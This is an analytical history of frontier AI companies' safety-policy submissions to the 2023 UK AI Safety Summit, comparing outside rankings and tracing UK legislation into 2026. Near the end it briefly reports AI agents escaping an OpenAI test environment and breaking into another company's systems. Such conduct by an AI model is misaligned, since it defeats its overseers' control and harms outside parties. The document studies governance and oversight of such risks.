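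Inflection's document is the shortest of these four. It covers all nine areas, in a different order from the government's, and for most of them describes what the company planned to do next. On capability scaling, Inflection promised a "disciplined, phased approach" in which it would increase the size of its models gradually and check their safety at each step. It did not say how large a step would be, what it would check or which result would make it stop. It also called continued progress in AI "imperative", which is hard to reconcile with a policy that is supposed to allow for a pause.

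Inflection was firmer about releases. It did not allow a model that failed its internal evaluations to launch, and its safety team, which was independent of the product teams, could delay a launch or scrap a feature. But the evaluation rule applied at launch, so it would not have stopped the company from training a dangerous model. The standards Inflection named concerned harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct and explicit material. It had begun work on biological risks and was expanding that work to chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

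#### A companion for decades

Inflection's main product was Pi, a chatbot that it presented as a personal AI. The company wrote in its submission that such systems could be "empathetic companions" that helped people develop intellectually and emotionally over years or decades. It acknowledged that doing this well required understanding both the risks and the opportunities, based on research in psychology and sociology. It was building a team to study them and planned to release its research as it entered 2024. Mental health professionals were already helping test how its models handled sensitive or difficult conversations.

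Inflection did not name any of the risks that the new team would study. The risks could include a user becoming dependent on a companion or trusting it enough to follow bad advice. A system that learned to support people emotionally might also become good at influencing them, and OpenAI had included persuasion among the frontier risks it planned to track. These harms could develop slowly, so testing single conversations before launch might miss them. Inflection had not yet published research on the effects of the relationship it was proposing, which could last for decades.

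Inflection AI's later *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* addresses one of these dangers more directly. It limits Pi to adults, tells users that they are talking to an AI and provides for Pi to interrupt conversations that could encourage suicide or self-harm.

#### Other commitments

Several of Inflection's smaller promises were specific enough for outsiders to check. Since July it had run a private scheme that rewarded people for finding flaws, including new ways to prompt a model past its safeguards, and it planned to open the scheme more widely to the public before the end of the year. It also promised to publish a technical safety paper and safety documentation with each new model. Unlike Amazon and Meta, it said governments should have official channels for receiving reports about models, and it offered to help design them.

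Inflection's lawyers and chief executive reviewed all the data it used for training. Its safety team watched for misuse around the clock, with automatic alerts for behaviour such as systematic attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The company was much less open about security. It claimed that its measures were competitive with "the best standards in the field", but withheld many details for security reasons. Amazon and Microsoft both described their main controls without obviously helping an attacker.

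### Scaling policies on 27 October 2023

In the table, "published" means a company had released a policy for responsible capability scaling, and "promised" means it had told the government it was preparing one.

| Company | Status | What the company had |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Neither | A comparison of Titan with internet access, but no rule for future models |
| Anthropic | Published | The Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September |
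| Google DeepMind | Promised, without a date | A possible scheme for sorting future models by risk |
| Inflection | Neither | No submission yet; three days later, a phased approach without thresholds |
| Meta | Neither | The White House commitments |
| Microsoft | Neither of its own | A reference to OpenAI's promised policy, and a joint board for reviewing releases |
| OpenAI | Promised, without a date | A list of risks to track and a new team to study them |

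METR reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also the only signatories that had released detailed policies before the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025, and Amazon and Meta eventually published frameworks too.

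## How outside analysts ranked the submissions

By the evening of 31 October, four days after the government announced the submissions, outside analysts had ranked them in two different ways. A review published by the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence marked six companies against the government's 42 practices. Nate Soares and Matthew Gray assessed whether the policies were any good. Both rankings put Meta last and Anthropic first or joint first, but they differed over OpenAI.

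### The Leverhulme review

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave a company 2 points for each practice its submission met, 1 point for each it "maybe" met and none for each it did not meet. The maximum score was 84. The 15 scorers included researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, specialists in AI regulation and alignment, forecasters, and people who worked on the security of language models. Some were credited as authors of the review and others stayed anonymous.

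The reviewers took their method from structured expert elicitation, in which specialists judge a question separately and then have a chance to discuss it. At least two people assigned and checked each score. There were 252 scores, covering 42 practices at each of six companies, so each scorer made about 34 judgements on average in a few days. The reviewers called their work a rapid review and invited criticism of it. They did not report how often scorers disagreed or how they settled disagreements.

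The reviewers put the individual scores in an open spreadsheet, where readers could enter their own and see how the totals changed. The article gives each company's percentage, and the points, grades and last column in the table follow from those percentages and the reviewers' marking scheme.

| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade | Practices it could have fully met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
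| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | 27 to 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | 21 to 31 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | 21 to 31 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | 20 to 31 |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | 7 to 24 |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | 1 to 20 |

Anthropic did particularly well on capability scaling, where it was the only company with a published policy. It lost points mainly on training data. The reviewers thought it had misread the government's question as one about users' data, so it did not explain how it collected or audited its training datasets or reduced the risks in them. They also complained that its answers were harder to analyse because they were spread over several web pages.

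Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points mainly on capability scaling. The reviewers could not tell whether OpenAI's promised policy would include risk thresholds, extra mitigations or preparations to pause. They also rated OpenAI's security slightly below that of the other developers, but called OpenAI's safety research excellent. They singled out Google DeepMind's procedure for approving datasets as notable and novel.

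Amazon lost points on model reporting, and Meta on security and misuse. No company met the practice on outside scrutiny of training data, or the one on preparing for the worst cases of misuse, which includes being able to withdraw a model quickly. None did particularly well at sharing information with governments.

### What the percentages can show

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote in summary that no company was meeting more than 82 per cent of best practices. Under the marking scheme, Anthropic could not have met 82 per cent of them, though most readers would take the sentence to mean that it did.

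Anthropic's score corresponds to 69 points, which it could have earned by fully meeting 27 practices and "maybe" meeting the other 15, or by fully meeting 34, "maybe" meeting one and failing seven. It therefore fully met between 64 and 81 per cent of the practices. The ranges for different companies overlap a good deal. OpenAI could have fully met 31 practices and Anthropic only 27, even though Anthropic scored seven points higher.

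The "maybe" score causes much of this difficulty, because it can mean that a company partly complies or that the scorer was unsure what the company meant. A company that fully meets 21 practices and ignores the other 21 scores 50 per cent, and so does one whose answers are so vague that it "maybe" meets all 42. A government deciding what to ask next would want to distinguish the two, because the first company needs to change what it does, while the second may only need to clarify its answers.

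#### Weights

Every practice counted equally, so each area's weight depended on how many practices officials had divided it into. Security had eight, or 19 per cent of the total. Capability scaling had seven, or 17 per cent, and vulnerabilities and AI-generated material each had three, or 7 per cent.

A company with nothing on capability scaling and full marks elsewhere would have scored 83 per cent, slightly more than Anthropic. The reviewers considered scaling policies a particular priority, but their marking scheme did not reflect that. A company with no marks for model evaluations and full marks elsewhere would have scored 90 per cent, an A. No real company could do this, because several of the other practices depend on evaluations, but it shows how little missing a single area lowers the total score.

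No other weighting was obviously better. If the reviewers had counted the nine areas equally, each practice on vulnerabilities would have been worth more than two and a half times as much as each practice on security. Weighting the areas by importance would have required the reviewers to agree on which risks mattered most, and people's views on that differed widely in 2023. Weighting each practice equally allowed them to finish in a weekend without having to settle that question.

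The weights matter for Anthropic's first place. It finished six points ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and capability scaling alone was worth 14. If Anthropic scored 13 of those 14 points and Google DeepMind scored 5, then Google DeepMind was ahead by 58 points to 56 across the other eight areas. This split is consistent with the totals and seems fairly likely, since Anthropic did especially well on capability scaling and Google DeepMind lost most of its points there. Anthropic's lead may therefore be almost entirely due to having published its RSP five weeks before.

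#### Lost points and close results

The reasons in the article cover only some of the points that companies lost. Amazon lost 35 points, but the only area the reviewers criticised in their paragraph on Amazon was worth six. Amazon had no policy on capability scaling, which could account for another 14, but at least 15 points still have no stated reason. Meta lost 44 points, and security and misuse can explain at most 28 of them.

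The three companies in the middle, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, scored too closely to separate. If the scorers had changed one of OpenAI's practices from "maybe" to fully met, it would have tied with the other two. Some of the grades were almost as sensitive to small changes. Anthropic would have dropped to a C with two fewer points, and Meta would have risen to an E with two more.

If a different pair of scorers had marked a quarter of the practices one point higher or lower, at random, a company's total would typically have moved by about three points, and the gap between two companies by four or five. By this rough estimate, the 13-point gap between OpenAI and Amazon is unlikely to be chance, while Anthropic's six-point lead is suggestive at best. The true rate of disagreement could be higher or lower than a quarter.

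The scores may also have been too generous overall. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's later assessment, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, complained that every company got 2 out of 2 for doing safety research, although the reader thought some were more than 100 times better at it than others.

Microsoft's result supports the complaint. The company lost 21 points, mainly on capability scaling. If "mainly" means at least 11 points, Microsoft lost at most ten on the other 35 practices and earned at least 86 per cent of the marks available for those practices. That is a high mark for a submission with no results from tests for dangerous capabilities, no outside audit of training data and no plan for withdrawing a model.

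### A standard published after the answers

The reviewers marked the companies on questions the companies had not set out to answer. The companies saw the paper before its release, but the UK Government had asked them only about nine broad areas, and Anthropic had written its answers three weeks before the paper came out. A company could therefore lose points for leaving out something nobody had asked about.

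This probably affected the marks for outside scrutiny of training data, since officials had not asked about independent auditors. Some of the six companies may not have considered the idea, let alone refused it. The marks still show what was missing from the public record, and a company that already had such audits would have had good reason to mention them.

The UK Government also meant the paper as a menu of practices, some of which a company may sensibly leave out. The review's scores don't reflect this, because a company gets zero whether it rejected a practice for good reasons or never considered it. The government is partly to blame for readers treating the menu as a standard, because its press release described the exercise as a way to encourage the sharing of "best practice".

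Amazon has the best case that the standard did not fit it. Officials wrote that some practices, including responsible capability scaling, were not designed for less capable systems, and Amazon's own Titan models were probably not at the frontier. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, Mowshowitz's charitable reading of Amazon's submission was that a company that isn't developing frontier models doesn't yet need a serious policy for them.

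Amazon scored nothing on the seven capability scaling practices. Leaving them out would raise its result from 58 to 70 per cent, a C. But Amazon had accepted an invitation to describe its policies on frontier AI and was selling access to Anthropic's models, so it had little basis for calling the subject irrelevant.

Meta could make a similar argument about the misuse chapter, since officials had written it for models offered through an API. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledged that Meta's low marks related to an "emotive debate" about open models, but did not adjust the score.

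Even if Meta had scored nothing on the six misuse practices, leaving them out would have raised its score to only 56 per cent on the remaining 36, just below Amazon's original score. To do much better, it would have to leave out the security practices as well, which is harder to justify. Meta had unreleased weights to protect and its own AI assistant to monitor, so many of the security and misuse practices applied to it.

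### Soares and Gray

Nate Soares (So8res) and Matthew Gray had seen the Leverhulme results when they published their own rankings just before the summit. They pointed out that the Leverhulme scorers had only asked whether the submissions satisfied the government, not whether the policies were good. Soares and Gray left out Inflection, which had joined the list too late for them to review.

Soares read the submissions quickly and filled in some gaps from what he already knew about the companies. He thought none of the policies was close to adequate, because all of them implied "huge and unnecessary risks". He would have given every company an F, though he said some had earned a much higher F than others.

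Soares's verdict depends on his belief that AI should not be scaled any further, which most of the Leverhulme scorers were not asked to consider. He wanted governments to aim for an indefinite pause, so no description of red teams or security controls could have earned a pass from him. For readers who don't share his view, his ranking is more useful than his grades because it reflects how seriously each company seemed to take the possibility of catastrophe.

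He ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI close behind, mainly because Anthropic's RSP seemed to take more seriously the possibility of the much more dangerous models covered by its fourth safety level. He said he might have missed equal seriousness in OpenAI's submission. He ranked Google DeepMind far behind OpenAI, with Microsoft just after it. He considered Amazon far worse than Microsoft, and Meta far worse than Amazon.

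Gray had read the submissions more closely. He considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's about equally good, and thought the comparison would mostly depend on the policy OpenAI had promised but not yet released. He also judged Amazon less harshly, placing it only modestly below Microsoft.

#### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Soares originally ranked Microsoft above Google DeepMind. He had the impression that Google DeepMind was steering the discussion towards short-term problems such as bias, and that Microsoft was using less "smoke and mirrors". Gray disagreed, arguing that Google DeepMind's answers were at least as good as Microsoft's in all nine areas.

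Gray accepted that much of Google DeepMind's submission amounted to asking readers to trust Google's long experience, which included a lot of work on bias. But he did not think the company was using bias to avoid the subject of catastrophe, because its list of reportable problems put biased behaviour next to help with a biological weapon. He wrote that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks, nuclear risks or catastrophes. He concluded that Microsoft wanted to keep its servers secure and obey the law, while Google DeepMind had understood that its models might help someone kill people.

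Gray overstated the contrast. Microsoft's long submission does briefly mention biosecurity as one of the subjects of its planned outside tests. But Gray was right that Microsoft concentrated on the security and quality of its products.

His argument persuaded Soares to move Google DeepMind slightly above Microsoft. In the published post, Soares also applied a lower standard: whether the companies at least paid lip service to many of the right ideals and priorities. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI met this standard and that Microsoft came close or narrowly met it, but that Google DeepMind did not and had produced "low-content corporate platitudes". This seems inconsistent with ranking Google DeepMind above Microsoft. Soares may have written the passage before he changed his mind, or he may have thought that Google DeepMind had a better policy despite expressing worse ideals.

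#### The three orderings

| Company | Leverhulme review | Soares | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 1st | Joint 1st |
| OpenAI | 4th, one point behind | 2nd, close behind | Joint 1st |
| Google DeepMind | Joint 2nd | 3rd, far behind OpenAI | 3rd, far behind the leaders |
| Microsoft | Joint 2nd | 4th, close behind | 4th, far behind Google DeepMind |
| Amazon | 5th, far behind | 5th, far behind | 5th, a little behind |
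| Meta | 6th, far behind | 6th, far behind | 6th, far behind |

These orderings are similar. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six companies, the Leverhulme review and Soares ordered only two differently: OpenAI with Google DeepMind, and OpenAI with Microsoft. Both differences depended on a single point out of 84 in the Leverhulme scoring. The analysts disagreed more about the size of the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which Soares and Gray considered wide and the Leverhulme scorers considered almost nonexistent.

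The marking scheme explains much of this. Gray thought OpenAI's greatest strength was its research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He found its answer to the government's question about research surprisingly good, and said the company had offered "the real deal". The Leverhulme scorers also admired the research, but they could give at most 2 points for any practice, and they gave every company 2 for conducting safety research. OpenAI could therefore fall far behind for having no finished scaling policy, and its unusually good research could do almost nothing to close the gap.

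Soares and Gray, by contrast, could choose what to consider and how much weight to give it. This let them recognise an outstanding answer, but it also makes their rankings hard to check. Another reader who cared more about security than about superhuman AI could read the same documents and rank Amazon near the top without making any mistake they could point to.

The agreement on first and last place is some evidence that those results don't depend on the method. It would be stronger if the assessments had been independent, but all the analysts read the same company documents, and Soares and Gray had access to the Leverhulme results.

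#### Gray's doubts about ranking at all

Gray thought the submissions mixed two subjects that require different skills. One is security, such as stopping outsiders from stealing model weights. The other is safe deployment, which means not releasing a system that goes out of control or helps a customer do something catastrophic. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to him to be thinking most seriously about deployment, but he doubted that either had security as impressive as Amazon's. (He added that he did not know whether Amazon's AI teams met the standards of the rest of the company.)

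If Gray is right, a single ranking hides the most useful information. A company may be good at protecting a dangerous model from theft and bad at deciding whether to sell it, or the reverse. Averaging the two lets strength in one offset weakness in the other, but excellent security is of little help if the company then gives the public access to a model it should have held back.

His more basic objection was that there "isn't actually much to evaluate" in written answers unless a company argues with the question or says something plainly foolish. A competent policy team can avoid both. On this view, Meta came last partly because it was unusually candid. Gray noted that Meta disputed the government's approach at several points. A more diplomatic company with the same practices might have written something bland and scored higher.

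Gray concluded that a meaningful evaluation would have to consider companies' records and their other statements, as he and Soares had tried to do. His point applies more strongly to the Leverhulme review, whose scorers measured how clearly each submission matched the government's paper. A company could have raised its score by adding a few well-chosen sentences. Still, there is some value in getting companies to publish such sentences, because journalists and politicians can later hold them to what they wrote.

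Gray was also drawn to Soares's proposal for independent actuaries because it is difficult to judge companies by their own words. Soares suggested that, in principle, a company should pay an insurance premium in proportion to the risk the actuaries estimated, with the money going immediately to the people the company endangered. He wanted estimates that people could broadly agree on, so that nobody had to rely on a company's assurance that it was being careful enough.

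This would spare the public from relying on companies' descriptions of themselves. But there had been no AI catastrophes to base premiums on, so two panels with different assumptions about how dangerous advanced AI was could set premiums that differed by a factor of a thousand. Soares recognised part of this difficulty when he asked for actuaries capable of appreciating the largest risks.

### Mowshowitz's assessment

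*On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which Mowshowitz published after the summit, reproduces the Leverhulme results under a heading that mistakenly attributes them to the UK. The government did not grade the companies. The error is understandable, because the reviewers used the government's own list as a marking scheme, but it gave the percentages an official standing they did not have.

Mowshowitz thought the relative rankings were right except for OpenAI, which he considered clearly second, behind Anthropic and well ahead of the rest. He also objected to marking one question at a time, and remarked that "reality does not grade on a curve", meaning that being better than one's competitors is no protection if all of them fall short of what safety requires.

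His case for OpenAI relied heavily on its past conduct. It had spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, and had been careful with earlier models too. He also liked that OpenAI's answer on scaling focused on catastrophic risk, but he found that it committed the company to nothing. A scorer who considered only the text would have had good reason to mark it down, which probably explains most of his disagreement with the Leverhulme result.

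He liked that Google DeepMind's scheme for future models applied before and during training, but he found nothing binding in it either. He dismissed Amazon's answers as generic corporate language. He was one of the few analysts to assess Inflection, and he found no content in its submission.

Mowshowitz was hardest on Meta, mainly because it would not promise to withhold the weights of a model that proved sufficiently capable. He joked that Meta's one-line answer on monitoring misuse at least showed that the company knew how little it could do after release.

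He was one of Anthropic's more sympathetic critics, but he also thought that most of its submission was diplomatic and added little to its existing policies, and that the RSP was the document that mattered. If he was right, Anthropic's score of 82 per cent partly reflects eight sets of answers that added little.

### Whether Anthropic deserved first place

Some critics thought the RSP promised less than it appeared to. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as arguing that the policy did not really specify any conditions under which Anthropic would stop scaling. In his view, it required the company to put certain security measures in place before going further, which Anthropic was confident it could do at any time, whatever its models' capabilities.

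Suppose a model in training reaches Anthropic's third safety level. The company activates the required security measures and continues training, pausing first if the measures aren't ready. The model's abilities determine when the measures are required, but nothing the company discovered about a level 3 model would be enough to stop training permanently. Anthropic also had to define level 4 before continuing, but it could choose the definition.

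Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, gave the policy more credit. He valued that it specified concrete test results that would trigger a move to level 3, stated a security goal for that level, and required the board to approve a definition of level 4 before Anthropic scaled past level 3. He thought there was a well over 90 per cent chance that the level 3 threshold would be triggered before an irreversible catastrophe. He also called the tests rough and preliminary, and wanted effective independent oversight of changes to the policy. Anthropic had consulted him when it developed the tests, so his opinion is well informed but not independent.

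Mowshowitz ended up between the two. He wanted firmer limits on training, and numbers in place of words such as "unlikely", which the RSP used to describe a model's chances of surviving on its own in the real world. He would have accepted 99 per cent confidence as a minimum but preferred 99.9. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that later company policies still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

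The Leverhulme scorers could not have captured Habryka's objection, because it applies to the government's guidance as much as to Anthropic. The UK Government asked companies to prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold "without the pre-agreed mitigations" in place. A company that always has its mitigations ready never has to pause, and would still get full marks. That is a flaw if the mitigations are not good enough to contain the model. Christiano thought a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to danger could make continued development defensible at 2023's level of risk.

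## The debate at Bletchley and the UK government's next steps

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, Michelle Donelan chaired a roundtable on what frontier AI developers should do to scale their models' capabilities responsibly. Participants discussed risk thresholds, risk assessments, promising mitigations in advance and ways to hold companies accountable. The opening chapter of the government's paper had covered much the same topics. That evening, the UK Government published notes on all eight of the day's roundtables in its role as summit chair. The notes were not a statement of British policy.

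### Company policies as a baseline

According to the notes, frontier companies were making significant progress on safety policies but had to develop them further in "months, not years". Participants still disagreed about how far developers should increase capabilities, and about whether anyone could prevent further increases. The notes are much firmer that governments still need to set standards and regulate, and they describe company policies as "just the baseline". Trusted outsiders, such as the safety institutes that Britain and the United States had just announced, would have to provide standardised tests.

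This went further than Rishi Sunak had six days earlier, when he said the UK would not rush to regulate. Donelan had chaired the discussion that called for regulation, but later that autumn she told MPs that she expected no AI bill in the coming session. The two positions are compatible only if regulation could wait and "months, not years" referred to the companies' work rather than Parliament's.

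The notes do not attribute any remark to a named person or company, so they do not show how company leaders defended their submissions or whether Meta, for example, accepted that its existing commitments were only a baseline.

Other groups discussed stronger measures. One, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, considered the risk of losing control of advanced systems and suggested that greater restrictions, or even a pause in some aspects of frontier development, might be suitable in the near term. A group of scientists under the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, thought developers should continue to bear the burden of proving their systems safe.

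The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) covers both days and describes how the roughly 150 participants used the October documents. They welcomed the government's paper for the "detailed precedent" it set, discussed the seven companies' policies, and pressed all frontier developers to publish such policies and develop them further. The summary does not compare the companies or identify a weakness in any submission, although outside analysts had already ranked six of them. The submissions seem to have served mainly to show that companies could publish their safety policies.

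Several participants wanted to eventually write voluntary commitments into law. Some suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, either for the current generation of models or once a model met certain capability thresholds. A model would then have to pass through "gates" before release. Under the policies that companies had submitted, developers controlled any such gates themselves. Participants also discussed government testing early in a training run. They left these ideas for later summits.

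### The agreement on testing

On 2 November, ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies agreed a statement on testing the next generation of models. The companies included Mistral AI, xAI and the seven that had published safety policies. The UK Government recorded that governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations took place before and after release. The governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity, share results where safe and work towards common standards. The companies agreed to support appropriate independent testing of their next models.

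Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding. The agreement does not specify how long before release testers would receive a model, or what a government could do if it found something dangerous. A week earlier, the UK government's paper had been stricter about the time and access that evaluators need.

In its press release, the UK government presented the agreement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. That fairly describes the testing, because until then outsiders had examined models at a developer's invitation and few governments had the staff to do so. But companies still decided whether to release a model, and could do so even if a government tester found alarming results.

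The UK faced a further difficulty because the governments accepted responsibility for outside evaluations of models developed "within their countries", and most of the companies at the session were American. Britain therefore depended on those companies' cooperation and, as it later found, on the US government's. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October 2026 that British testing had resumed, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

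### The case for waiting

In February 2024, the government set out its fullest argument for delaying legislation in its response to the consultation on the white paper. It accepted that every country would eventually need binding rules for the most capable systems, but objected to writing them before anyone understood the risks. Developers did not always know what a model could do until they tested it, and officials knew less than developers. A law written with so little knowledge might target the wrong risks, go out of date quickly or discourage useful products. Voluntary measures would let officials learn what worked before legislating, including whether a company should pause under some conditions.

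The submissions give this argument some support. Anthropic had the only published scaling policy, and its triggers were loosely worded. Any thresholds that Parliament wrote into law that autumn would have been largely guesswork.

Officials also explained what would change their minds. They would consider legislation if:

- existing mitigations were no longer adequate, and they had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risk;
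- they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the problem;
- they were confident that binding rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition.

Business groups liked this caution. According to Computer Weekly, Benjamin Reid of the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' organisation, praised ministers for "avoiding the temptation to rush to legislate".

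The conditions are hard to meet partly because the system is voluntary. To lose confidence in the companies, officials would need evidence that some were breaking their promises, and no law required the companies to provide it. The government acknowledged part of the problem, writing that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, that their commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would be harder to manage as more firms built such systems.

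Critics of self-regulation could build their best case from those admissions. A developer with a scaling policy chooses the threshold, designs the test, interprets the result and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and it may lose a great deal of money if it decides cautiously. Publishing the policy does not let outsiders check whether the company followed it. Sunak accepted much of this when he said that companies should not mark their own homework. His remedy was a public body that could test models, while his critics wanted someone with the power to act on the results.

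The argument for waiting is much stronger for detailed safety limits than for access and reporting requirements. Nobody knew in 2023 what score on a biological weapons test should stop a release. But officials did not need to know that to require companies to report their test results, and such a duty would have given them the evidence they said they lacked. *From Principles to Rules* proposed a similar middle course for scaling policies. The remaining objection is that even a reporting duty needs definitions, staff and penalties, and a badly drafted one might burden small firms that pose little risk.

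### The open letter of 30 October

Civil society groups instead complained that the summit was "a closed door event" too concerned with speculation about remote existential risks, and that the corporations building frontier systems were trying to shape the rules for those systems. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, announced that more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners had signed the open letter to Sunak. The signatories included the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the main American and European trade union federations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Mozilla.

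The signatories gave examples of harm already happening. Employers were using algorithms to dismiss people, and lenders were profiling applicants unfairly by identity or postcode. They also listed biometric surveillance, discredited forms of predictive policing, and the pressure on artists and small businesses as a few large companies gained power. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were themselves using AI in ways that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale. Kate Bell of the TUC complained that unions had no proper representation at a meeting about a technology that already affected who was hired and fired.

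The government could reply that the summit did not ignore these subjects. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired a roundtable on AI's effects on society, which concluded that existing frontier systems threatened democracy, human rights and equality, and called on governments to involve a wide range of citizens. Participants at the summit noted that work on frontier risks did not rule out work on present ones. Britain also already had regulators for employment, data protection and discrimination. A narrow subject probably made agreement more likely at a two-day meeting.

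That reply is more convincing about the agenda than about the guest list. To show that it had consulted widely, the UK government cited preparatory events at the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK. The first three are scholarly or research bodies, and techUK represents the technology industry. None of the four represents workers or people harmed by automated decisions.

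The letter also shows a limit of the exercise that better answers from the companies would not have removed. Donelan put her questions to developers. Some dealt with bias and privacy, but a worker dismissed by an algorithm has a grievance against the employer, who may be using simple software that no frontier company made, and even a perfect scaling policy would not help that worker. The signatories argued that tackling such harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks. This is plausible for measures such as a right to challenge decisions, but less convincing for biological weapons or the theft of model weights, which require quite different expertise and safeguards.

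### The paper and the new institute

In its February 2024 response, the UK Government said that Donelan had written to seven frontier companies asking them to publish their safety policies, and that all seven had done so before the summit. If that is accurate, nobody refused, and Mistral AI and xAI have no entries on the government's list because she never asked them. The account also suggests that she wanted publication from the start, although none of the nine questions that Amazon reproduced mentions publication. Officials wrote it several months later, when the exercise already looked like a success, so the letter itself would be better evidence.

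In its response, the government also promised to encourage companies to develop their safety and scaling policies during 2024 and, as part of that work, to update its paper on safety processes by the end of the year. Judging by the update log on the paper's page, it did not update the paper under the original title, though the log would not show guidance that officials published elsewhere under another name. Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024, which may explain why the plan lapsed.

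Most of the government's effort went into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as Britain's contribution to the testing agreement. By the end of 2023, the technology department had more than 160 people working on AI, including the institute's staff, up from about 20 in February.

The February response gave the institute three main functions: evaluating advanced systems, conducting research and exchanging information. Checking companies' policies against the government's paper was not among them. Officials also stressed that the institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe, because the available tests could not justify doing so. If the institute found a dangerous capability, it would discuss mitigations with the developer and work with existing regulators where appropriate.

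The institute did fill one gap in the paper, which had left open who should receive companies' reports of dangerous models. Within months, Britain had a body with the expertise to read these reports, though companies still had no duty to send any.

### Legislation since 2024

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. The government had introduced no such legislation by 12 October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power. The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, still relied on voluntary cooperation.

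Ministers had publicly accepted the need for binding rules, so the old argument for waiting does not fully explain this delay. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Pressure for legislation grew after the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. The government's 7 September update on AI listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill and a single regulator.

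On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes a sceptical Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who pointed out that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

#### The cyber security bill

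A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services and their suppliers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details would come through further regulations and consultation.

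Commentators disagreed about how much power this would give the government. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller thought the clause too weak. He wrote in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but leaves reporting of near misses voluntary. Miller's company works in AI security, so he has an interest in stricter monitoring. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

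Both commentators could be right, since a power can be broad after an incident and still do little to prevent one. Responsible capability scaling requires decisions before an incident, while a company can still stop training a model or keep it from the public. On either reading, the amendment does not substitute for a law on scaling policies.

#### Ten gaps

The most detailed case for such a law came from the House of Commons in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. At least eight concern matters for which the government suggested voluntary practices in 2023.

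| Gap the committee found in 2026 | What the government suggested to companies in 2023 |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Set your own testable thresholds |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | Give outside evaluators suitable access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Include outside verification |
| Weak controls on training and internal use | Apply mitigations before release where necessary |
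| No required safety evidence before release | Assess the remaining risk and inform the authorities |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents | Report incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop a deployment | Prepare to pause, and to withdraw a model quickly |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | Release in stages, with open weights last, if at all |

The other two gaps concern liability and whistleblower protection. The overlap shows that Britain had identified most of these problems three years earlier and had left companies to decide what to do about them. The committee may not have taken its list from the government's paper, since many researchers and governments were discussing the same ideas by 2026.

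Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee found that companies used different safety thresholds and still judged for themselves whether their systems met them. It recommended legislation in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the institute would provide technical evidence, and the regulator could pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. These powers would let the authorities act when a company reported a dangerous model, a situation for which the government's 2023 paper had not set out a response.

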